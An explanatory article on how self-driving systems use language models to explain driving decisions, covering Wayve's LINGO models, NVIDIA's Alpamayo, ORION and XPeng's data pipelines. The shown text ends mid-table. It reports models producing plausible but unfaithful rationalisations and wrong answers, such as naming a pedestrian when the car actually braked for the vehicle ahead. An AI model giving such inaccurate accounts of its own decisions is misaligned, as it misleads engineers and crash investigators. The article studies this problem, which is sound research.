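# Asking self-driving cars to explain their decisions through language models

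## What it means to question a self-driving car

Some self-driving systems include a language model that answers questions about the driving, such as "Why did you slow down?", in ordinary sentences. Engineers are the main users so far, and passengers may use these models later. The idea reached a wide audience on 14 September 2023, when the London company Wayve launched a model called LINGO-1.

In *This driverless car company is using chatbots to make its vehicles smarter*, Heaven (2023) described a demonstration by Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive. Kendall played footage from the camera on one of the company's Jaguar cars, jumped to a random spot and typed questions. The model's answer to "What hazards do you see?" was that there was a school on the left, and its answer to "Why did you stop?" was that the traffic light was red. Kendall then asked how many storeys a building on the right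 had, a question he said he would never have thought of asking. The model's answer was three, and Kendall said that Wayve had never trained it to do that.

Wayve hoped that engineers could find flaws faster by asking a car to explain a mistake than by going through video and error reports. Language might also reduce the number of clips needed for training. A few clips with short notes on how to behave and what to consider could replace thousands of clips of a car braking for a pedestrian, according to the launch post that The Decoder's *Knight Rider Lite* summarises. Wayve added in its press release, *Robot car talk*, that it could draw on the Highway Code (the official British rules of the road) when retraining its models, and that explanations would help close a gap in public trust. The company also had passengers in mind. Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re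 thinking* quotes Wayve on a "unique dialogue" between people and vehicles that could make the systems easier to understand.

The release gave no figures for any of these benefits. On trust, *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Wayve's researchers, cites a 2020 survey in which 60% of participants said they would trust autonomous vehicles more if they better understood how the system worked. Participants were predicting their own reactions, and a sentence from a language model may not give them the understanding they had in mind.

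Outside researchers were interested but wary. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Heaven he was impressed by a demo he had tried. He asked what-if questions such as "What would you do if the light were green?" and almost every time got "a very precise answer". He thought such a system gave a much better idea of how well the software understood driving, which made weak spots easier to find. Lerrel Pinto of New York University liked the explanations but wondered what happens when the model makes things up. He did not trust language models to be factual and was not sure he could trust them to run his car. Upol Ehsan, who works on explainable AI at Georgia Tech, called large language models "great bullshitters" and wanted a prominent warning on their output.

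When the *Financial Times* tried LINGO-1, someone asked whether the car could park at a roadside spot that had a bus stop. The model answered yes, and Kendall remarked that it might need "a little more training" (Davies, *UK AI company launches self-drive tech that explains actions*). He also said that LINGO-1 was about 60% as accurate as a human and "not perfect" (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft-backed self-driving car startup Wayve might finally have an answer*).

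Anyone can catch a wrong answer about a bus stop by looking at the road. An explanation such as "Because the traffic light is red" is harder to judge. The light may well have been red, but whether it made the car stop depends on what happened inside the driving software.

### Why nobody can look the reason up

All the software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration makes up the driving stack. One part of it, the planner, chooses where the car will go in the next few seconds. The planner's output is a trajectory, a series of future positions, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write as

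$$\mathbf{a}_t = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{\Phi}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the action the planner picks at time $t$, each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ is a point on the ground that the car should reach at step $i$, and $\Phi$ is the number of steps. If the steps are equally spaced in time, the planner slows the car by putting the points closer together. The list doesn't include the reason for slowing, so it looks the same whether the planner slowed for a child, a red light or a shadow.

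An older kind of self-driving stack uses separate modules to detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a path, and people write much of the logic by hand. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* says such systems rely on thousands of hand-coded rules and a high-definition map. If a car of this type brakes, an engineer can usually trace the decision to the rule that applied and the detected object that triggered it. But hand-written rules work badly in situations their writers never imagined, and an error in an early module spreads to the later ones.

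Wayve, which grew out of Kendall's doctoral research in 2017, chose the alternative, an end-to-end driving model. Engineers train a single neural network to turn sensor input into a trajectory, with no hand-written stages in between. No line of code in such a network makes the car give way at a crossing. The network learns mostly by imitating human driving, and whatever it learns about crossings is spread across the numerical weights that training adjusts. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) point out in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* that the network has no explainable states or labels, only patterns of activation. According to Ingenia, Wayve's model has to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second. Critics call these systems black boxes because an engineer could print all of those numbers and be no closer to knowing why the car braked.

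End-to-end driving systems are less opaque than they used to be. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current systems keep some internal structure, such as a top-down representation of the scene or a map of which space is occupied. They still count as end-to-end because all of their parts are trained towards the final driving behaviour. An engineer can sometimes confirm that such a system registered a pedestrian, but this doesn't show why the car braked, because the system could have planned the same path without the pedestrian.

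A language model seems to offer a way around the problem, since its output is already in words. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video as input. Given a few seconds of footage and a question, it produces text. A driving vision-language-action model (VLA) produces both text and a trajectory.

Wayve applied the second label to LINGO-1 but also called it an "open-loop driving commentator", which is more informative. In open loop, engineers run a model on recorded driving that it cannot alter, whereas in closed loop the model's outputs move a real or simulated car. The day after the launch, Mao (2023) noted in *Autonomous Driving Trinity* that connecting LINGO-1's reasoning to the driving was still a plan. The "you" was therefore ambiguous when Kendall typed "Why did you stop?" He was asking about the planner, but the reply came from a commentator whose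 words had played no part in the stop.

Later designs bring the two closer together. *ExploreVLA* (2026) describes the path from early systems that only narrated driving scenes to recent driving VLAs such as Alpamayo-R1, which ties written reasoning about causes to the trajectory it predicts. Such writing is a reasoning trace, meaning text that a driving VLA produces unprompted along with a trajectory and that states what the car will do and why. Kendall's demonstration consisted of after-the-fact answers, which are replies to questions asked after the decision. A reasoning trace at least exists at the time of the decision, though that alone does not prove that it influenced the decision.

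### Who asks, and what they ask

Questions to a car fall into three kinds, and they differ mainly in how anyone could check the answer.

"What hazards do you see?" is a scene question. A person with the footage can check most answers to it, though what counts as a hazard is partly a matter of judgement. "Why did you stop?" is a reason question. An answer to it includes a fact about the road and a claim that this fact produced the decision, and the footage can be used to check only the fact.

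"What if the light were green?" is a counterfactual question. *WaymoQA* (2025), a set of test questions on safety-critical driving scenes, defines such questions as hypothetical deviations from the current situation and includes 1,616 for still images and 316 for video. There is no footage to check an answer against, because the event never happened. *Robusto-2* (2026), which puts the same driving questions to people and to VLMs, treats its hypothetical questions as having no proper ground truth.

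That is a little too pessimistic when the question is about a particular planner. Engineers can change the light in the planner's input, run it again and see whether the car pulls away in the new trajectory. But Heaven reports no such check to support Abbeel's favourable verdict, and even a very precise answer to a what-if question may be wrong about what the car would do.

Researchers divide the questions more finely than this. Marcu and colleagues use nine competencies: action, justification, attention, identification, localisation, description, counting, anticipation and counterfactual reasoning. Most of these fit easily into scene, reason or what-if, but attention is harder to place because it covers two kinds of question. "What should a driver pay attention to here?" is about the road, while "What are you paying attention to?" is about the planner, and a model can answer the second as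 if it were the first without anybody noticing. The nine categories are still in use; *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) uses the LingoQA questions as a test, alongside WaymoQA's.

The people asking also want different things. Engineers want to improve the system, and they usually ask about a recording, when they have time to study the answer. A safety driver, who sits behind the wheel of a test car ready to take over (British law required one in Wayve's trials), has perhaps a second or two and mostly needs to know whether the software has missed something. Passengers want to know whether they should worry. After a collision, investigators want to know what the planner responded to at a particular moment, and the answer may have serious consequences.

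### A car slows before a zebra crossing

Suppose a car slows as it approaches a zebra crossing, a striped crossing where drivers give way to pedestrians. Someone asks why, and the answer is "because a pedestrian is about to cross". This is an ordinary explanation for a driving decision. Wayve's driving operators wrote a similar label for the LingoQA training data, which reads "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop".

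An answer is correct if its claims about the road scene are true. If there is no pedestrian on the pavement, this answer is incorrect.

Or suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb and about to step out, but the planner slowed the car because the vehicle ahead braked, and would have done so without the pedestrian. The answer is now correct, since its description of the road is accurate. It is still not faithful, because a faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the decision. Anyone reviewing the video would accept the answer. An engineer who believed it would conclude that the planner gives way to pedestrians at crossings, but this episode is no evidence of that. The conclusion could prove wrong at the next crossing, where there might be a pedestrian and no vehicle ahead.

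In the best case, the answer is correct because the pedestrian is there, and faithful because the planner slowed for the pedestrian. To a passenger, this case looks identical to the previous one.

In a fourth case, the pavement is empty, but the network misclassified a signpost as a person and the planner braked for it. The answer "Because a pedestrian is about to cross" is then incorrect, because there is no pedestrian, but faithful, because it gives the planner's actual reason for braking. It would confuse a passenger but be useful to an engineer trying to find the fault. In practice, the planner may also have slowed partly for a pedestrian and partly for the vehicle ahead, in which case an answer that mentions only one of them is partly faithful.

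In all of these cases the answer sounds plausible, meaning that a human listener finds it convincing, whether or not it is correct or faithful. Fluent language models are good at producing plausible explanations. In one example from tests by Marcu and colleagues, the question was whether acceleration was necessary. The human answer was no, because a vehicle was stopping ahead. The model also answered no, but because the car was already driving at the speed limit. That is a sensible reason for a driver to give, but it leaves out the stopping vehicle.

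How convincing people find an explanation seems to depend partly on its form. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports on explanations that people wrote for the behaviour of vehicles in short video clips. Raters found explanations more satisfying when the prompt had invited the writer to give a purpose than when it had steered the writer away from purposes. Whether the supposed driver was a human or a machine made no difference to the perceived quality. The study did not test false explanations against true ones, but it suggests that people would tend to find "I slowed to let someone cross" more satisfying than an account of how the network weighted its inputs, even where only the account of the network is accurate.

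Kim and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2018, five years before LINGO-1. They called an explanation introspective if it draws on the system's internal state, and a rationalisation if it justifies the behaviour after the event. They argued that rationalisations can help users accept the car but are less useful for understanding what causes its behaviour. The people who wrote their reference explanations watched dashcam videos and described, as a driving instructor might, what the driver was doing and why, so the explanations give an observer's reasons for a human's driving. Kim and colleagues noted that nobody can collect the equivalent from the network that controls the car. A person with the video can therefore judge whether an answer is correct, but to find out whether it is faithful, someone has to experiment on the planner, for example by removing only the pedestrian from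 the picture and seeing whether the car still slows.

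## Four ways to connect a language model to the driving system

Engineers have connected language models to driving systems in four main ways, which differ in how the model's words can reach the planner, if they can at all. Knowing a system's design therefore answers part of the question of faithfulness before any test is run. If the words could not reach the planner, they did not cause the trajectory, however well they describe it.

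Let $x$ be the scene, meaning everything the software receives: camera frames, the car's own recent motion and any route instruction. Let $a$ be the trajectory and $c$ the text. Then $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that a model produces $c$ when its input is $x$. The output can depend on anything to the right of the bar.

| Arrangement | Formula | Could the text have caused this trajectory? |
|---|---|---|
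| Separate commentator | $p(c \mid x, a)$ | No |
| Parallel outputs from one network | $p(c \mid x)$ and $p(a \mid x)$ | No |
| Action first, then text | $p(a \mid x)\,p(c \mid a, x)$ | No, though it could affect later ones if it stays in the input |
| Text first, then action | $p(c \mid x)\,p(a \mid c, x)$ | Possibly |

An arrangement with a "no" in the last column can still produce faithful explanations, because a text can identify the real cause of a decision without having influenced it. But the language model must have access to information about that cause, and some of these arrangements give it little.

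### A separate commentator

A commentator is a second model outside the driving system. It receives the video and, in the fullest version, a record of what the car did, then produces text. The driving can influence the commentary, but not the other way around.

LINGO-1 was of this type. Wayve said in 2024, when it introduced the successor, LINGO-2, that it had never integrated LINGO-1's commentary with the driving model, so the driving decisions had not informed the commentary. Early descriptions had suggested a closer connection. Wayve wrote at the launch that people could ask which factors had "affected its driving decisions", and The Decoder reported that the model inserted textual logic between perception and action.

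By that account, LINGO-1 may not have had the planner's trajectory as an input. It could have talked about stopping without the trajectory, because video shows that a car has stopped.

Suppose two planners slow down along exactly the same path at the same zebra crossing, one because of the pedestrian and the other because the vehicle ahead is braking. A commentator would receive identical inputs in both cases and have no basis for giving different answers, so an explanation that was faithful to one planner would be unfaithful to the other.

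Engineers can narrow this gap by giving the commentator something from inside the driving network. Kim and colleagues tried this in 2018, in the same work as their human-written explanations, BDD-X. They trained the explanation network to concentrate on the image regions to which the driving network gave more weight. A later system, Hint-AD, goes further. *VLAD* (Gariboldi, Tokida and colleagues, 2025) says that it gives a VLM the intermediate outputs of an end-to-end system's perception, prediction and planning parts. Two planners that slowed for different reasons would probably differ in those outputs, so this kind of commentator could in principle tell them apart, though it would have had no influence on either.

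### Parallel outputs from one network

Another option is to build one network with two outputs. The camera frames pass through shared layers, after which one branch produces text and another, usually called a planning head, produces the trajectory. In symbols,

$$p(c, a \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

so once the scene is fixed, neither output depends on the other.

In this design, the text does not affect the trajectory, so the car would follow the same path if an engineer deleted the text branch. The two will often agree because they come from the same network at the same moment, and a pedestrian registered in the shared layers can affect both. This agreement can make them seem more closely connected than they are.

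OmniDrive appears to have a planning head that does not take the written reasoning as an input. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether editing the written reasoning of several driving VLAs would change the path. They left OmniDrive out because its design made the experiment pointless. However, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, describe OmniDrive as predicting its trajectory as text, which would be a different arrangement. The two groups may have had different versions in mind.

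*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, describes post-hoc rationalisation as the main risk with descriptive text of this kind. The text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action head produced the action. Wayve researchers make a related argument about question answering in *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They argue that it is useful for driving only if it is aligned with the model's actions, since the answers could otherwise be inconsistent with what the model does.

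Some systems pass only part of the language model's output to the planner. In VLAD, which researchers at Gifu University and the car-parts maker DENSO built, a VLM produces a short command, such as "turn left", and a written rationale for it. Only the command goes to the planner, an existing end-to-end system called VAD, which combines it with the camera images. In one example, the route called for a left turn, but people were crossing the junction. The VLM recommended going straight for the time being, and VAD slowed the car. The language model clearly affected the driving, but its sentence about the pedestrians never reached VAD. VAD would have planned the same path if someone had replaced that sentence with nonsense and left the command alone.

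### Action first, then text

Wayve's LINGO-2 combines driving and commentary in one model. According to the launch announcement, carried by Automotive World, it was the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads. A vision model converts the camera images into tokens, the small units that language models process. A language model takes these tokens, along with the car's speed and route, and produces a trajectory and a commentary. The car's controller follows the trajectory.

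The language model is autoregressive, meaning it produces one token at a time, and each token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. So if the model produces the trajectory tokens before the commentary, the trajectory can influence the commentary but not the reverse.

LINGO-2 normally seems to produce the action before the text, but this is an inference. IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary* says the model predicts a trajectory and then produces commentary, but this is a trade journalist's paraphrase, and "then" may not reflect the actual order. Wayve provides somewhat better evidence. It explained that swapping the order of the text and action tokens turns language into a prompt for the driving, so the action presumably comes first by default.

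Generating the text before the action allows a phrase like "slowing for the cyclist" to alter the car's path, rather than only comment on a path that already exists. A person could also type the phrase as an instruction.

The formula for the text, $p(c \mid a, x)$, is the same as for a separate commentator, but here the network that produces the commentary also planned the path, so it can use the numbers it computed while planning. This makes a faithful explanation more feasible but doesn't ensure one, because the network could just as well learn to take a finished trajectory that slows down and attach the reason people usually give for slowing in such a scene.

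### Text first, then action

When the text comes first, it can influence the trajectory that follows. The formula alone does not show this. By the chain rule of probability,

$$p(a \mid x)\,p(c \mid a, x) = p(c, a \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\,p(a \mid c, x)$$

so two models could produce the same pairs of text and trajectory, equally often, and differ only in which half they generate first. The difference matters when somebody intervenes. Suppose an engineer replaces "slow down for the pedestrian" with "keep going" as soon as the text appears. In a text-first model the trajectory does not exist yet and may come out differently. In an action-first model the edit comes too late.

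Early text-first systems depended on their text more heavily than current ones do. Shao (2024), in *LMDrive*, describes a common recipe. Software turned the detected objects and the navigation command into a written description, a language model produced a written decision, and more software converted that decision into control commands. The last step had only the text to work from, so its formula was $p(a \mid c)$, without the $x$. If the text contained a decision to brake and the car braked, the decision had caused the braking. (Any reason written beside it might still have been decoration.)

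Two later systems passed images directly to the language model, which makes them part of the history of the driving VLA. DriveGPT4 took in video and typed questions and returned control signals and explanations. Waymo's EMMA, which uses Google's Gemini model, produced its planned path as text.

Writing a path as text is a weak point because language models handle numbers poorly. Fu and colleagues compared several output formats using the same sensor inputs, vision encoder and language model. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulator, the version that wrote its path as text successfully completed 13% of the routes. Their own system, ORION, which has a dedicated planner, completed 55%.

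Results like this are why designers now generate the trajectory with special tokens or a separate network. But this change also weakened the link between the text and the driving. In $p(a \mid c, x)$, the trajectory can depend on the words, the scene, or both, and a network that can predict the trajectory from the images alone can learn to ignore the words.

#### AutoVLA

AutoVLA stays closest to a single stream of text. It extends Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose VLM, with a codebook of tokens that each stand for a small physical movement. The model generates its written reasoning and then the movement tokens in one sequence, so each movement token can depend directly on the preceding images and every word of the reasoning.

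#### ORION

ORION comes from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the electric-car division of Xiaomi. Its planner never receives the words. The language model first produces answers about the current scene, what happened earlier and what the car should do. It then produces one special planning token, $s$:

$$s \sim p(s \mid x_s, x_h, x_q, x_a)$$

Here $x_s$ stands for the tokens that describe the current scene, $x_h$ for those that carry information from earlier frames, $x_q$ for the user's question or instruction, and $x_a$ for the answers the model has just generated. The planner turns $s$ into a trajectory, $p(a \mid s)$.

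Manalu and colleagues rightly note that this planner works from the planning token, not from the emitted text. The text can still affect the plan, because the model computes $s$ partly from the answers. Any such effect must pass through that one token, which also depends on the scene tokens.

#### The Alpamayo models

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) processes images, the car's own motion, reasoning and trajectory in that fixed order, and each item can depend on all the earlier ones. A VLM called Cosmos-Reason produces the reasoning as a short trace. Manalu and colleagues reproduce an example from the later Alpamayo-1.5: "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane".

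A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the path by a diffusion method, meaning that it starts from random numbers and refines them. The numbers stand for 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature (how sharply the car turns), one for each tenth of a second. By default there are ten steps of refinement:

$$u_{k+1} = u_k + 0.1\,v(u_k, x, c)$$

In this equation, $u_k$ is the list of pairs after $k$ steps, and $v$ is the change that the action expert computes. A standard formula for vehicle motion converts the final list into positions on the road.

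The action expert receives the $x$ and $c$ inside $v$ as a cache of the internal numbers that the language part computed for the images, the motion and the reasoning. The reasoning sentence can therefore affect the path, but so can the images, and the architecture doesn't determine how much each contributes.

Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture but different training. NVIDIA kept the basic division in Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026. A "reasoner" with 32 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) processes video from up to seven cameras and generates the trace. An action expert with 2 billion parameters then converts the reasoner's internal representation into a trajectory.

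### What the text costs in time

An autoregressive model runs once for each token, so generating text takes time. This delays only the explanation with a commentator or an action-first model, but with a text-first model it also delays the car's action.

Gariboldi and colleagues timed VLAD's explanations. A detailed one, which covered the surroundings and the road users to watch, took 3.4 seconds, and a brief justification took just under 0.9 seconds. Compressing the model's weights to four bits each saved less than a tenth of a second in either case. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 47 metres in the time the detailed explanation takes and 12 metres in the time the brief one takes.

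Gariboldi and colleagues argue that the brief version is fast enough for explanations, because people cannot follow a stream of reasons any faster, but they concede that it may be too slow for commands. This matters for VLAD because the same VLM produces both.

Written reasoning can take longer still. Tang and colleagues cite results for OneVL, a system that replaces written reasoning with a few internal tokens that are not words. On NAVSIM, a planning benchmark, the comparison model that wrote out its reasoning took 6.58 seconds and scored 88.29, while OneVL took 4.46 seconds and scored 88.84. Both are too slow for a moving car, but the comparison suggests that some of the time spent writing out reasoning did not improve the driving.

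Alpamayo-R1 is much faster. NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds from input to output in road tests, during which a car at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres. This is partly because the traces are short and the action expert refines the whole path at once, whereas the language part would have to generate 128 trajectory tokens one after another. NVIDIA also limited the amount of video by using only the two forward-facing cameras in its experiments, out of seven on its test cars. The standard encoder turns each camera image into 160 tokens, so more cameras mean more computation. However, the researchers also tried an encoder that compresses the images by up to 20 times.

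These measurements come from different tasks and hardware, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. They show that a text-first model can run quickly enough to drive if its text is brief. ORION is not yet fast enough. Fu and colleagues list its heavy computation as a limitation in real-time driving and hope to reduce it by compressing the model.

Designers can also cut the text further. Some systems generate reasoning only in difficult scenes. Others learn from written reasoning during training but don't generate it on the road, and Tang and colleagues suggest that training may be where written reasoning is most useful. Cutting the text is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves most of the car's decisions without a reasoning trace, so anyone who wants a reason has to ask afterwards.

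### The run that drives and the run that answers

A question typed after the event usually starts a new run of the model. During the drive, the model used the scene to produce a trajectory and possibly a reasoning trace. When an engineer later types "Why did you slow down?", the software combines the footage and the question into a new input and runs the model again. NVIDIA's guide to Alpamayo 2 Super describes separate workflows for generating trajectories with reasoning traces and for asking questions about a driving scene.

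If $q$ is the question and $x'$ the material that the software supplies with it, the answer $c'$ comes from

$$c' \sim p(c' \mid x', q)$$

The original trajectory $a$ and trace $c$ do not appear in this formula, so the answer can depend on them only if somebody recorded them and included them in $x'$. So although a text-first model's trace could affect the steering during the drive, the model is closer to a commentator when a person questions it later.

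The new run has some advantage over a true commentator because it uses the same weights as the driving run, so any general habit of the model, such as slowing for people at the kerb, may show up in both. But the answer is then a kind of prediction about what happened on one occasion, based on the model's usual behaviour. At the zebra crossing where the planner slowed only because the vehicle ahead braked, such an answer could easily name the pedestrian as the reason.

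The numbers that the network computed during the drive are normally gone by the time anyone asks about it, unless they were saved. Running the model again on the same frames may not recreate them. NVIDIA's example code picks each word of the trace partly at random from the likely candidates, and the action expert starts from random noise, so a second run can produce a different reason and a different path. But the code also fixes the seed of the random number generator, so an engineer who has logged the seed and the exact inputs should be able to repeat a run closely, then change one input to see its effect.

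The answering run can also have too much information. A recorded clip often continues past the decision, so it may show a pedestrian stepping out a second after the car began to slow. The planner could not have reacted to that, but an answer based on the whole clip might give it as the reason. *Alpamayo-R1* reports the same problem in existing training data, where explanations sometimes cite events that happened after the decision because whoever or whatever wrote the explanation had the full video.

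One way to close the gap is to put the question into the driving run. ORION's design allows this because the question and answers come before the planning token. But the question then becomes an input to the decision. Asking "Is that cyclist about to pull out?" could make the car slow down, for the same reason that language acts as a prompt when LINGO-2's order is swapped. A passenger who was only curious could influence the driving, and an engineer could change the behaviour the question was meant to examine.

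Engineers could instead save the model's intermediate values from the driving run and have it continue from them when someone asks a question. Alpamayo-R1 already computes a suitable cache because its action expert needs one. Storing a cache for every decision would take a lot of space, and the model would need training to use it. The answer might still not be faithful, but it would at least come from the state in which the model made the decision. Without such a record, anyone relying on an after-the-fact answer should check which frames the answering run received and whether its inputs included the original path.

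## How the model learns to give reasons, and whether it drives better for it

A general language model can already write "because a pedestrian is about to cross", since people often write such sentences. To write it for the right footage, the model needs training examples that pair footage with reasons. How people make those examples largely determines what the model's reasons can mean.

### From a short label to a finished answer

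Wayve's expert drivers, some of them former driving instructors, talked aloud at the wheel about why they sped up or slowed down and which hazards they had noticed, Heaven reported. The company then fine-tuned LINGO-1 (trained an existing model further) on this commentary. Live commentary has an advantage over notes that someone adds to a recording afterwards, because the driver is describing their own decision and doesn't yet know what will happen next.

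Wayve's LingoQA data set depends more on such notes. Marcu and colleagues assembled about 28,000 clips and 419,900 question-answer pairs. Each clip lasts four seconds, and the model receives five still frames from it. The data consist of an action set about driving behaviour and a scenery set about what is visible.

For the action set, Wayve took moments from recorded drives when the car changed its behaviour by braking, accelerating, turning, changing lane or going through a narrow gap. Driving operators gave each moment a short label. Perception software and the car's own records added details such as traffic lights, detected pedestrians, weather, speed and steering angle. Wayve used templates to combine all this with sample questions and hints about the expected answers in a prompt for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions, answered them and wrote more.

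The zebra-crossing label from earlier, "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop", went through this process. As an illustration, GPT-3.5 might have turned it into the question "What are you doing, and why?" and the answer "I am stopping because there is a pedestrian on the zebra crossing." It would then have written further pairs about the same moment, perhaps one on what deserves attention and one on whether it is safe to accelerate. The action set has about 11 pairs per clip, so most of its wording comes from GPT-3.5 and not from the operators. (The paper's text gives 167,774 pairs for this set and its table gives 267,800. Only the larger number fits the total.)

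"Should stop" is an operator's judgement about what a driver ought to do, whereas the finished answer is a slightly different claim, about what the car is doing and what made it do so. The answer is also in the first person. LingoQA's trained model gives similar answers, such as "I am decelerating because of the stationary truck ahead", but the operators were not describing what happens inside a neural network.

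The scenery set started from much denser notes. Annotators captioned three half-hour drives second by second, in about 15 categories that included the driver's actions and justifications, pedestrians, road layout, weather and buildings. GPT-4 turned the captions into about 43 question-answer pairs per clip. More than a third of LingoQA therefore comes from 90 minutes of driving, with much more variety in the questions than in the roads. If LINGO-1 learned from similar captions, its answer about the three-storey building is a little less surprising than Kendall suggested.

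### Labels built around a decision

NVIDIA's researchers thought that many existing explanations were too loose to teach a model to drive. *Alpamayo-R1* gives examples from earlier data sets. Some recommended caution without naming any manoeuvre, and others gave sunny weather or a wide road as a cause. In one case the car went straight on despite a navigation command to turn left, and the explanation suggested that the turn might come later.

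Their replacement, the chain-of-causation data set, starts from the car's decision. The team first selects clips in which the car clearly acts for a reason, either to react to an event or to prepare for one. They then mark the moment of the decision, called a keyframe, which divides the clip into a past and a future. From the past part, an annotator records only what influenced the decision, such as a red light or a cyclist in the lane. The annotator also picks the decision from a fixed list, choosing at most one of seven options for speed and at most one of eight for sideways movement. The last step combines the decision and its causes into a sentence.

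On the list, "lead obstacle following" means keeping a safe time gap to the vehicle ahead, and "yield" means slowing or stopping to give priority to particular road users, such as pedestrians. If the vehicle ahead brakes while a pedestrian waits at the zebra crossing, the annotator has to pick one of these, even though the footage may not show which is right. Either label is more useful than "be cautious". Annotators can mark their uncertainty as low or high, but only about unclear signals or what another road user might do next, not about the cause of the decision.

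NVIDIA produces these labels through a mix of human work and automatic labelling. For related data, it gave a VLM such as Qwen3-VL the car's speed and manoeuvres and had it explain the behaviour. NVIDIA now offers Alpamayo 2 Super as a tool developers can use to label their own clips, with each explanation tied to regions of the image. An AI-generated summary on the company's page lists a similarity of 0.652 between the tool's labels and experts' labels on 8,000 clips. It lists the same figure for question answering, a different task, so one of the two may be a mistake.

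### Reasons inferred from a recorded path

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, has automated the process almost completely. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *XCoT-VLA*, start with the path that a car actually took. Software examines the stretch from three seconds before a given moment to six seconds after it and works out what the car did, for example that it slowed and held its lane. Several VLMs then receive the scene and this description of the action, and each proposes an explanation. The software sorts the explanations into a fixed set of categories and keeps the reason on which the models agree most:

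$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} S(r \mid o, \mathbf{a})$$

Here $o$ is the scene, $\mathbf{a}$ is what the car did, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of proposed reasons, and $S$ measures the agreement between the models. The pipeline then discards the sentences and keeps two to six codes. A right turn near a pedestrian might be coded as "prepare for right turn", "decelerate" and "yield to hazard".

This method produced 3.1 million of the 3.62 million training examples. Human annotators handled 200,000 complicated interactions, and fixed rules labelled 320,000 lane changes.

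Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the same motion can have different causes, so they look for agreement between models. But agreement helps only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Several VLMs with similar training could all name the pedestrian at the zebra crossing as the cause when the driver was responding to the brake lights ahead.

### Whose reason the model learns

In all of these data sets, the reason belongs to somebody other than the model. It may be a driver's own account, an operator's view of what a driver should do, or a guess by another model about a recorded path. Training can't correct this, as the usual objective shows. Let $x$ be the scene and $y$ the target text, which in a text-first model continues into the recorded path. Training adjusts the model to reduce

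$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $y_j$ is the $j$th token of the target and $y_{<j}$ is everything before it. The loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the words in the label. Nothing in the formula compares those words with the computation that produced the model's own trajectory. A model whose planner reacts only to brake lights would still get full credit for naming the pedestrian, provided that the annotator named the pedestrian too.

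A model could still use a reason it learned from someone else's labels when it decides how to drive. This happens if a text-first model learns to write "yield to the pedestrian" and its trajectory then depends on that phrase. NVIDIA's researchers aim for this when they argue that reasoning should be a functional part of the system. The labels alone don't ensure it, because the model can still learn to ignore the words.

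Like answers based on a whole clip, labels can contain hindsight. An annotator might name a pedestrian who stepped out only after the car began to slow. A model trained to produce that label from earlier frames, where no pedestrian is visible, learns to mention pedestrians in places where they often turn up. On the road, it might then report one who isn't there.

NVIDIA deals with this by using keyframes and requiring every cause to appear before the decision. The annotator still has to look past the keyframe to record the decision, which is the first thing the car did afterward, because the model has to learn to predict what the driver did. The annotator therefore already knows the outcome when looking for causes, and someone who knows that the car stopped will look for reasons to stop.

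Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, took this further with DriveMind, a data set built from about 50,000 samples of real driving. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the camera images, the true positions of nearby objects and the path that the human driver went on to take, and had it explain the logic of that path. Human experts reviewed roughly 5,000 of the explanations and sent back two. The reviewers found nearly all of these sensible, but could not tell whether they matched the drivers' reasons, because nobody had recorded those.

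### Does language improve the driving?

Kendall told Heaven that language helps in teaching a car because most of an image is irrelevant to driving. A driver doesn't care about the sky or the colour of the car in front, he said, while words can pick out what matters: "A few words can be worth a thousand images." He said that training goes much faster when the car is told how to drive as well as shown. Heaven's article gives no measurement of this, and neither does LingoQA, since Marcu and colleagues tested answers rather than driving decisions.

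The claim is open to doubt because words describe distances and speeds poorly, and similarity in meaning is not a reliable guide to how a driver should respond. Tang and colleagues give the example of a rubbish bin and a stalled car, which are far apart in meaning but call for the same response.

To test this directly, researchers would train models on different amounts of footage, with and without words, and measure how much footage the words replace. The studies below test a related question, whether a finished model drives better because it learned to reason.

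NVIDIA reports the most favourable results, for its own model, Alpamayo-R1. Compared with a version trained only on trajectories, it planned at best 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In closed-loop simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. Alpamayo-R1 also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training favours those that score best. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the written reasons and how much from the rest of the training.

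#### Words against short codes

XPeng's experiments separate the options more clearly. Wu and colleagues compared four versions of their model, all with the same vision component and trajectory decoder. They measured the gap in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path over six seconds, both averaged over the whole path (average displacement error, ADE) and at its end point (final displacement error, FDE).

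| What the model produces before the path | ADE along the road, general driving | ADE sideways, general driving | FDE sideways, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.65 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
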